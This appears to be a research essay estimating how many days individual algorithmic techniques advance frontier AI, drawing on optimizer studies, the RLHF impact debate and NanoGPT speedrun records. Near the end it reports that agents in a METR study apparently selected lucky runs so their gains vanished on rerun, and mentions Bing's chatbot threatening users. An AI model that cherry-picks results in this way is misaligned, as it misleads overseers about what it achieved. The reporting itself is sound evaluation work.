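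The reply is fairly convincing for models of this size. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the settings for all four optimizers they compared on the larger models, and the results got no better. Wen and colleagues predicted separate settings for each optimizer, but at 1.2 billion parameters they fully checked those predictions only for AdamW. If their predictions were less accurate for Muon, its gain would look too small.

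But leading models have far more than 1.4 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether the gain holds at their scale. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, so at least one developer thought it worth using in a model that large. This doesn't show how much compute it saved.

The ranking of optimizers also depends on batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* that some simple optimizers beat AdamW when batches were large enough but lost that advantage in a model of 720 million parameters. Two others, MARS and AdEMAMix, did best at that size. Wen and colleagues had ranked MARS below Muon, and they think the results disagree mainly because Semenov's team did most of its tuning with much smaller batches.

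### Other reasons a gain can shrink

Filtering out low-quality text may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from the oldest to the newest was 12.0 for datasets and 3.7 for designs. They warn that the data gain may be smaller in frontier models. Low-quality text takes up capacity that a large model can spare more easily than a small one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages many times. Forethought cites a paper that found it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute.

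Leading companies know that small experiments can mislead. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. But these companies can test across a wider range of scales than academics can. Josephson notes that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips counts as small at a leading laboratory but would be out of reach for most independent researchers. A gain that such a company has confirmed at several sizes deserves much more trust than one measured in a 50-million-parameter model.

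A researcher without those resources can still train at three or four sizes, retune at each one and report how the gain changes. That trend matters as much as the gain itself, and measuring it takes repeated runs because noise can look like a change with scale. In Patel and Han's results, one design from the middle of the period beat the 2019 design at every budget up to about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then did worse at 10¹⁹. They suspect noise in the benchmark, since the newer design still had the lower loss.

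### Multi-query attention

Multi-query attention looked almost useless in small models, but large models later depended on it. A transformer's attention mechanism has many parallel parts called heads. As the model generates text, each head normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 64 heads stores one sixty-fourth as much.

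When Noam Shazeer introduced multi-query attention in 2019, he tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that these models performed about as well as they did with ordinary attention. As models grew larger and texts longer, the stored keys and values took up a large share of the chips' memory. Google then used multi-query attention in PaLM, and other developers used it in Falcon and StarCoder.

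Josephson treats this as a clear case of a technique that needs a lot of compute to show its value. But its estimated CEG for training is 1, meaning no gain, so the small experiments measured its effect on training compute correctly. They did not capture a benefit in memory and running costs that became important only later. Patel and Han had the same difficulty with grouped-query attention, a milder version in which groups of heads share keys and values. It doesn't show up in their measurements.

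Our formula gives multi-query attention a frontier advance of zero days, which is probably too low. Reinforcement learning now requires a model to write a lot of text during training, so generating text more efficiently can leave more of the budget for learning. Estimating that benefit would require testing the whole training process at a realistic size, with long texts.

### When techniques overlap

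Gains measured separately often don't multiply as expected. If the individual gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The four components that distinguish the modern transformer from the retro one would together give a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33.

Part of this shortfall comes from mixing two measurement methods. The individual gains came from single training curves, while the combined gains came from lines fitted across many model sizes. When measured from single training curves as well, the combined gains were 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the whole move from the LSTM. The gains still overlap, but for the four components the overlap is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

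Days add when gains multiply, so adding the days for separate gains overstates the total if the gains overlap. At our rate of 15, the predicted gain of 3.55 converts to 171 days, while the measured gain converts to 38 days if it is 1.33 and 134 days if it is 2.7. Converting each ablation separately and adding the results would therefore overstate the four components' combined contribution by 37 to 133 days. For the whole move from the LSTM, the predicted gain converts to 415 days and the measured gain of 7.9 converts to 279.

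The excess arises because the components of a modern transformer work well together, so removing one loses more performance than adding it originally gained. Gundlach and colleagues compare their ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because none of its other parts suit that engine.

The credit also depends on the order in which techniques arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that techniques A and B each give a gain of 1.3 alone but only 1.4 together, because they fix the same weakness. The combined gain is worth 45 days. Whichever technique comes first gets 35 days of credit, and the other gets 10. An ablation of the finished model would give each 10 days and leave 25 unassigned.

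Now suppose A and B depend on each other, so that each gives only 1.1 alone but they still give 1.4 together. Whichever comes first gets 13 days and the other gets 32. Measured by ablating the finished model, each would get 32 days, or 65 in total, although the pair is worth only 45.

The experiments fit this second pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a modern model, the separate gains added up to more than the total gain, whereas they added up to slightly less when the XLab team added parts to an old model. Neither experiment is large, but we would expect a difference in that direction if the components help one another.

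The baseline for a frontier advance is whatever leading developers already had, so we credit techniques in the order they appeared. These credits add up to the correct total, although a later technique may get credit for making earlier ones work better. Averaging each technique's contribution over every possible order would share out the credit without regard to dates, but we couldn't use the average to work out what would have happened without the technique.

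Data and model improvements can also overlap. Patel and Han's separate compute gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44. When they directly compared the newest data and design with the oldest, they found a gain of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, so multiplying the separate gains would have overstated the total threefold. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in their benchmark scores, but that good fit doesn't make it safe to multiply the compute gains.

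### Progress against which baseline?

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method we compare with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in using more compute each year. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year. Measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the advantage stays at the assumed factor of 2, so the rate of progress is zero. Both measurements are correct, but the 63% growth comes from using more compute, not from any new discovery.

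At our rate of 15, the lead over a world that had kept using LSTMs would grow by about 66 days every year. The true figure would be higher, because that rate includes some of the transformer's growing advantage, which a world still using LSTMs would not have.

This affects how we convert any new technique's gain into calendar time. Researchers normally measure a new technique against today's methods, so the growth rate in the formula should use today's methods as its reference too. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency behind our rate of 15 is based on models going back to 2012, so part of it may come from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction helping more at larger scale. That part isn't algorithmic progress relative to a modern transformer.

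In the extreme case where nothing new contributed, effective compute relative to today's methods would grow only as fast as training compute. A technique with a constant gain of 1.2 would then bring the frontier forward by 41 days instead of 25. The true figure is probably between the two, since developers have clearly kept finding better data and some better methods.

The research-time equivalent changes by a larger factor. In Forethought's comparison, which uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, efficiency from 2017 to 2025 doubled about every 7 months along the actual path of rising compute and about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 1.2× gain is equivalent to 56 days of research at the faster pace and 104 at the slower one. Even at the slower pace, most of the progress came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so for researchers who already use transformers,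 a 1.2× gain could represent considerably more than 104 days of work.

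## Would the gain have arrived anyway?

The invented technique, with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05, brings the frontier forward by 6.6 days if the gain holds in the largest models and leading developers use it because somebody published it. But leading developers ignore some published techniques, and they may already use others in secret. If another team would have had the same idea a few months later, the 6.6-day lead lasts only until then.

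### Which techniques reach large models

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence about which techniques developers adopt. Barnett read the published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that their developers used.

Many of the 36 innovations came from outside the company that used them. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett thinks developers are more likely to cite their own work than other people's. Academic researchers produced 7 of the 36, including AdamW and FlashAttention, and companies produced the other 29.

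Adoption can be very slow. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used warp specialisation, a way of dividing work within a chip that dates from February 2014. By contrast, academics published a method for finishing training on high-quality data in May 2024, and Meta described its use in Llama 3 that July. Two months is very little time to change a large training run, so Meta may already have been working on something similar.

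Only five innovations appear on both models' lists: the transformer, byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens), rotary position embedding, AdamW, and ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model. The true overlap is probably larger, because the lists depend on what each developer chose to describe and cite.

We can't use the catalogue to estimate how often developers adopt published techniques, because it contains only techniques they adopted. To find that rate, a researcher would have to start with a set of new papers and follow them for several years.

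When only some developers adopt a small improvement, the frontier's expected advance is the full advance multiplied by the chance that an adopter builds the leading model. If four companies are equally likely to lead and two of them use the invented technique, the frontier moves forward by 3.3 days on average. If the only adopter is seven weeks behind the leader, the frontier doesn't move.

### Techniques that leaders already have

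Publication also adds nothing at the frontier if the leading company already has the technique or something equally good. If there is a 30% chance of that, the expected advance falls from 6.6 days to 4.6. Companies rarely reveal enough for outsiders to estimate this chance properly, which is also why Barnett had to leave out closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The compute needed to develop a technique gives a rough idea of how many other teams could have found it. Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in each paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The innovation that used the most compute, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. Nine innovations needed a negligible number of operations, although some of those required a large cluster for testing. About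 half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

Many teams could therefore have afforded the experiments. But these figures leave out unsuccessful experiments and much of the later large-scale testing. Even a cheap experiment may also not be run for years because nobody thinks of it.

The compute requirement also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median requirement for these innovations will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. That is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so leading companies could easily supply that much compute, but most university groups couldn't.

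Some similar techniques in the catalogue were published within months of each other. In December 2021, Google researchers described a way to compute attention with much less memory, and FlashAttention followed in May 2022. Separate teams published work on 8-bit arithmetic for neural networks in June and August 2022. The methods differ, and the later teams could have read the earlier papers, so we can't use these gaps to estimate how long independent rediscovery would have taken. But several groups were working on the same problems at about the same time.

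### How quickly the lead fades

Suppose that, without the original discovery, somebody else would have found the technique after an average delay of D, and that the chance of this happening was the same every day. The probability that nobody would have found it by time T is then exp(−T/D). The full lead remains until the rediscovery and disappears afterwards, so

expected advance after time T = initial advance × exp(−T/D).

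If D and T are both one year, the invented technique's 6.6 days become 6.6 × exp(−1), or 2.4 days. The table gives the result for other delays.

| Mean delay before rediscovery (D) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 days | 0.9 days | 0.02 days |
| 1 year | 4.0 days | 2.4 days | 0.3 days |
| 3 years | 5.6 days | 4.7 days | 2.4 days |

The 2.4 days are an average over two possible outcomes. There is a 37% chance that nobody would have found the technique within a year, in which case the whole 6.6-day lead remains, and a 63% chance that the lead is gone. In practice, the lead would take a little longer to disappear because developers would need time to adopt the rediscovered technique.

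The right value of T depends on the question. It is about one year for questions about the models released next year, and five years for questions about a dangerous level of capability that AI might reach in five years. With T at five years and D at one year, the expected advance is only about an hour.

That one-hour estimate assumes D is known with certainty. If D has a 90% chance of being one year and a 10% chance of being ten years, the expected advance after five years rises to about eleven hours. For distant dates, most of the expected effect comes from the possibility that the technique was unusually hard to find.

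A constant daily chance is also a simplification, because the chance probably rises as more researchers join the field and the problem becomes more valuable to solve. The lead would then fade more slowly at first and faster later.

### Gains that outlast rediscovery

The model includes only the direct saving in compute. A technique may also speed up other research, and that benefit can last past the date when somebody else would have found the technique.

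A technique that reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Suppose the invented technique lets researchers run 5% more experiments, and algorithms improve 5% faster as a result. With D at one year, this speedup would last a year on average and produce 18 extra days of algorithmic progress, which would bring the frontier forward by about 7 days. That is as large as the technique's direct effect. But a full 5% speedup is an extreme case, because research also depends on people's time and researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first.

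One discovery can also lead to another. Rotary position embedding came out in February 2021, and in September 2023 another team published a change to one of its settings that helped models handle longer texts. Llama 3 uses both. If the original method had arrived a year later, the later change might also have been delayed, or it might have arrived on time if researchers were mainly waiting for a reason to train on longer texts.

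The people who would have rediscovered a technique can also spend their time on something else. This adds more to the gain if they have other good ideas to pursue.

A new technique may also attract investment, which pays for more chips and researchers. This effect was central to a dispute about RLHF, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 against some people in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good by making AI more useful and profitable. He had wanted to show that training AI on expensive human judgements was practical, so that researchers could move on to the harder problem of judging answers that people can't easily evaluate.

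Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that would also make it more certain that somebody would develop it. He expected the same to be true of most safety research. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small.

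In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models placed him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Christiano called them wild guesses, but they aren't obviously too small. If he ranked close to 100th and everyone above him contributed at least 0.3%, together they would account for about 30% of the field's progress.

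### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

The main critic in the comments, whom Christiano identifies as Oliver, thought RLHF had mattered far more. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Oliver considered RLHF roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

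Oliver also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. He said a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that apart from Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which makes his argument somewhat stronger.

Christiano answered that OpenAI had made other significant improvements since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Oliver objected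 that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI.

The available comparisons couldn't settle this. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and the later text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But other commenters pointed out that the two models may also have differed in their training data, and that some researchers count training on highly rated answers as a form of RLHF.

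In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, began insulting and threatening its users. Oliver took this as evidence for his view, because Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF hadn't shown some of Sydney's faults. A third suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones. If so, tests of average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, because companies hesitate to release a chatbot that might embarrass them.

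### From dollars to weeks

Oliver guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. With investment defined that broadly, ChatGPT's $10 billion was a rise of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano had earlier found the figure unreasonable because he had a much narrower definition in mind.

Christiano and Oliver then gave their estimates in time:

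| Event | Estimated by | How much earlier advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment rises by 2–5% | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| Investment rises by 2–5% for a single year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Oliver | 8–16 weeks |

Oliver's estimate was higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, making it three to five times as effective. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

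These are judgements about investment and competition, and neither man calculated a compute-equivalent gain. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lasting 2–5% rise in training compute would bring AI forward by 2.7 to 6.6 days. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is two to three times as long, which is plausible because investment also pays for researchers and experiments. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues' overly optimistic estimate of a 3,900-fold gain from OpenAI's instruction training would convert to about three years.

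The estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of them. Oliver attributed at least half to RLHF, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. If Christiano was right that ordinary training on good conversations would have worked about as well, RLHF's share of his 1 to 4 weeks is close to zero.

The $10 billion also doesn't account for what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought investors would have realised how capable language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, if not before. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the extra investment forward by at most about 15 weeks. Advanced AI would arrive 15 weeks earlier only if everything else it depends on, such as new chip factories and trained researchers, also arrived that much earlier. Oliver's range of 8 to 16 weeks is hard to reconcile with this, unless the race that ChatGPT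 started would have been much weaker without it.

Christiano had another reason for doubting large effects. Many other events had influenced AI investment, including the founding of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer and decisions by Google's leadership. If each is credited with a huge effect, the effects soon add up to more than the total variation in investment.

He later acknowledged that this argument was weaker than it sounded, because the squares of independent effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each raise or lower it by $10 billion. Another commenter noted that when two founders need each other to start a company, each can truthfully say that the whole company depended on them. Credit calculated this way can add up to more than the total, as it does for techniques that work only in combination.

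### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture responded to Christiano in February 2023. It accepted that somebody might eventually have developed RLHF, but rejected the general assumption that others will soon find whatever seems obvious to one researcher. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure to find every useful idea.

According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting for a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then began training models to reason step by step, which made the models much more capable.

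In our model, Conjecture was arguing for a larger D. If even such a simple idea took three years to spread, the invented technique would still have an expected lead of 4.7 days after one year, instead of 2.4. But the example also shows that a discovery doesn't advance the frontier until leading developers use it, which in this case took years. Rohin Shah asked what evidence there was that the delay had drastically slowed progress. It may not have, because the models of the time were much weaker and might have gained less from the technique.

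Shah also objected to Conjecture's graph, in which a supposedly small early gain makes dangerous AI arrive much sooner. He pointed out that the gain in the graph was as large as everything the rest of the field would achieve in a third to a half of the time remaining. Conjecture replied that the graph was meant only to illustrate compounding. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, and that investment grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more after ten years.

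The sum would be about $12 billion. But if all other AI investment grows at the same rate, the discovery still adds the same percentage to the total, so the time gained doesn't increase.

### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Christiano thought part of any lead would disappear even without rediscovery. In a reply to Conjecture, he suggested that making AI look a year better now might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Better AI encourages companies to buy chips, train staff and build products, but these take time, so they can't move forward by the full year.

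Christiano had made a related argument in defence of RLHF. If developers avoid a useful method, their models have abilities nobody has brought out yet, which people in AI safety call an overhang. He argued that progress then looks slow until somebody adopts the method and investors realise what the models can do, at which point it speeds up. He thought this was especially likely with RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, because developers can add either quickly.

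He also placed more value on time close to the arrival of dangerous AI, because safety researchers can learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If faster progress now loses a year and slower progress later regains half a year, the loss and gain are equal when a later year is worth twice as much as a present one. He still thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3.

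Conjecture argued that removing an overhang amounts to discovering new capabilities sooner, and that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe. In the discussion with Christiano, it added that the field's direction had been less inevitable than he assumed. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have continued with smaller, more specialised systems. If so, an early result can redirect the field, and neither a fixed lead in days nor a delay before rediscovery can describe that effect.

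Evidence on whether large advances change later progress is limited. A researcher from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described an unpublished analysis of past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. That would fit an advance simply making later progress happen earlier, and would count against both Christiano's later slowdown and Conjecture's growing lead. But the analysis used a small, probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics.

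### Can one person's work matter?

The same disagreement arose in an online discussion about publishing interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally. One participant argued that almost no individual has a substantial effect on AI capabilities. He doubted that the work of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, explained even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities, and said that if an effect of that size counts as substantial, so do a thousand other things.

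Another participant agreed that almost nobody reaches 0.1%, but thought this was the wrong comparison because shared rules about what to publish might change the speed of progress by around 10%. Over a year, 0.1% is about nine hours of progress and 10% is about five weeks. The first participant accepted that publication rules could have a large effect on capabilities, but opposed the proposed rules because they would also slow interpretability research, which he expected to make AI safer.

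They disagreed more about whether interpretability speeds up AI at all. The second participant pointed out that university courses use articles by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and took this as a sign that the articles make people better at building models. The first participant thought teachers chose the articles because they were interesting and well presented. He offered to bet at even odds that none of them would be among the ten readings that good machine-learning engineers most often recommended.

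A third participant said that Olah's work on image models hadn't improved those models, and that his articles on recurrent networks no longer mattered because developers had switched to transformers. The second participant replied that the underlying ideas also apply to language models. Even a survey of engineers' favourite readings wouldn't show how much training compute the articles had saved, so it couldn't give a figure in days.

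## What do the dated records of the NanoGPT speedrun show?

Unlike the arguments about RLHF, the NanoGPT speedrun has dated measurements of what each piece of work contributed and of what other people achieved soon afterwards. It is a public contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. Every entrant uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen.

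In a note from April 2026, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, so the latest method was 31 times as fast as the first.

Because the hardware is fixed, training time is a reasonable substitute for training compute. According to Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's own page, entrants had cut training time by a factor of 15 and training text by a factor of about 14 by early 2025, so most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic. We can therefore treat the old time divided by the new time as an approximate CEG and convert it into days, using the contest's rate of progress as g. The result is a research-time equivalent because entrants can't add chips.

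### How much came from shallow changes

METR sorted the records by how hard each idea was to find, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Shallow changes include adjusting a setting or switching to a new software library. Moderate changes adapt a known technique in a way that takes expertise. Deep changes are new ideas or unexpected uses of old ones. A breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt, and METR's example is Muon, the optimizer that later studies compared with AdamW.

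Shallow and moderate changes together produced "roughly 21x of the 31x" speed-up. Because speed-ups multiply, deep changes and breakthroughs contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. On the logarithmic scale we use for days, shallow and moderate changes account for 88% of the progress, rather than the two-thirds you get by dividing 21 by 31.

METR also classified where the ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total after rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas account for about 14% of the progress. The classification is partly subjective, and the records leave out ideas that failed.

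### Four records in days

Between 28 May 2024 and 26 January 2025, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes, which is equivalent to a factor of 60 a year. Over the whole period to March 2026, the rate was a factor of about 7 a year. The table converts four records into calendar time at both rates. The last column shows how long later records would have taken to make up for each change if it had been missing.

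| Change | Date | Minutes before and after | Gain | Days at the early rate | Days at the whole-contest rate | Days until later records made up the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 4 October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | 21 | 44 | 10 |
| PyTorch upgrade | 18 October 2024 | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| FlexAttention | 19 November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | 32 | 68 | 46 |
| Lower logit softcap | 4 January 2025 | 3.57 → 3.4 | 1.05 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

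FlexAttention is a tool for running customised forms of attention efficiently in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. METR describes the switch to FlexAttention as a "30% speedup", meaning that training time fell by 30%, from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Training therefore became 1.43 times as fast, which corresponds to 32 days at the early rate. Reading the phrase as 1.30 times as fast would give 23 days.

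The logit softcap limits how extreme the model's raw scores for the next token can become. An entrant lowered the limit from 30 to 15, which gave a gain of 1.05, the same as our invented technique's. METR classes the change as shallow.

For the last column, suppose nobody had introduced Muon but every later record had still saved the same proportion of time on the same date. On 14 October 2024, a group of changes to the model's design made training 1.47 times as fast. Without Muon, those changes would have reduced the time from 31.4 minutes to 21.4, which is below the 24.9 that Muon had achieved ten days earlier. These figures differ from the formula's because records come in steps, which may be a few days or several weeks apart.

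Muon's lead was also larger than ten days at later levels. Entrants improved Muon a week after its first record, and then spread its calculations across the eight chips. The three records together give a gain of 1.63. The contest passed 4.8 minutes on 24 November 2024. Without the three records, it would have reached that level on 26 January 2025, 63 days later.

If the target is 4.66 minutes instead, a change of less than 3%, the lead grows from two months to more than seven. Entrants reached that time on 24 November as well, but without Muon they would have needed other improvements that they didn't make until after July 2025. The lead grows so much because the contest had almost stopped in between. The longer figure is probably too high, since entrants without Muon would have had an obvious weakness to work on during those quiet months.

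### The same gain in different periods

The value of a 1.05 gain depends heavily on the period we use to measure normal progress.

| Period | Record time (minutes) | Yearly factor | Days for a gain of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 → 2.93 | 60 | 4 |
| January to May 2025 | 3.01 → 2.98 | 1.04 | about 500 |
| July to October 2025 | 3.0 → 2.33 | 2.7 | 18 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.33 → 1.43 | 3.2 | 15 |
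| Whole contest to March 2026 | 45 → 1.43 | 7 | 9 |

The figure of 500 days is almost meaningless because it depends so heavily on which time is used for the January record. The organisers changed the timing rules after that record and re-timed it twice, at 2.997 minutes and then, with newer software, at 3.014. The table uses 3.014, but 2.997 would give about 960 days. With the original time of 2.933, measured under the old rules, record times would appear to have risen, and the gain would be worth a negative number of days.

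Progress was uneven even during the fast period. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024, and then training became 8.5 times as fast in under four months. At that rate, a 1.05-fold gain is worth less than three days.

At the other extreme, METR cites two analyses that found the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. At that rate, a 1.05 gain is worth 34 to 38 days.

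The contest began with an old design, and the first 20 records mostly caught up by adding techniques that researchers elsewhere had already developed. METR (2026) estimated in July that each 1% improvement initially took entrants a little over an hour of labour, worth about $200, and that from January 2025 onwards it took about 16 hours.

The later figure seems to have stayed steady while the training time halved from about 3 minutes to 1.5. If so, the standstill may have happened because people spent less time on the contest, rather than because improvements suddenly became harder to find. The burst that followed is consistent with this. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a hobbyist who had been studying language models in his free time for six months, and he writes that most of the improvements it describes were his own. The contest's rate of progress, and therefore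 the number of days any other contribution is worth, depended largely on one person's free time.

Hours of work may therefore be a steadier unit for this contest than days. At 16 hours for each 1%, a 1.05-fold gain equals nearly 80 hours of work in any period since January 2025. But METR calls its estimate highly uncertain. The estimate relies on two contributors' memories of six records and on a language model's guesses about the rest, and it omits the research behind ideas that entrants borrowed.

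### Muon in large models

Muon is the best available test of whether a contest gain reaches larger models. METR reports that developers used it to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so its use isn't limited to small models. Both came out in July 2025, nine months after Muon's first record.

The contest gives three estimates of Muon's gain. The first Muon record implies a gain of 1.26, the organisers estimate that training without Muon takes about 1.5 times as much text, and the three Muon records together give 1.63. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, these gains would be worth 31, 55 and 66 days if they held at the frontier. The optimizer tests on models of about a billion parameters give 13 to 45 days.

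GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 were trained with Muon, but neither was the most capable model when it came out, so their use of Muon doesn't show that it advanced the frontier. To establish that, we would need to know whether a leading company such as OpenAI or Google used it.

In January 2025, Jordan applied the contest's methods together to a larger model, with 350 million parameters, and training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, making it about 12 times faster. The same methods had made training the small model 15 times faster.

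An earlier test used a model of 1.5 billion parameters and the methods available on 18 October 2024. The model matched the original GPT-2 of that size on a test of everyday reasoning and cost $233 to train, while Karpathy's replication cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same methods had made training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast. This test and the later one measure different things, but both suggest that most, but not all, of the gain remains when the model is three to twelve times as large. Both models were still far smaller than one with a trillion parameters.

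According to the contest's page, some methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as logit softcapping. The one real record in our table with a gain of 1.05 may therefore provide no benefit at the frontier.

### Measuring AI agents against human progress

AI agents have begun entering the contest, and their results show how hard it is to measure a small contribution. *Aster* (2026) describes an agent that cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, mainly by using the chips' memory more efficiently. At the contest's pace between October 2025 and March 2026, that cut is worth about five days of progress. METR notes that each of the four official records credited to agents by April 2026 also has a human co-contributor, so we don't know how much of the work the agents did.

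METR's July study gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their methods, so the agents had been selecting lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%, which converts to roughly five days, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, or roughly three days. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes responsible for 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which reduces the figures to about three days and one and a half days.

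Human entrants face the same measurement problem. In one case METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the next contributor's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the same code. With the new method it took 86.22 seconds, so the maintainer credited an improvement of 0.52 seconds, which is smaller than the 0.64-second difference between the machines.

The starting point also matters. For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990, a 1.02-fold gain. They built on methods that people had recently published, and when the researchers required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

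In a later test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access and started them from an older baseline of 3,290 steps. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to the best human result of 2,600. A summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, an evaluation by the company Intology, reports that coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their compute adjusting settings. The two percentages come from different tasks and different agents, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much agents improved.

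Neither percentage measures a frontier advance, because people had already made the progress that the agents were trying to match. An agent may also remember how people made that progress. METR found that Claude Opus 4.7, when started from a November 2024 record, proposed applying "known speedrun improvements" from later records.

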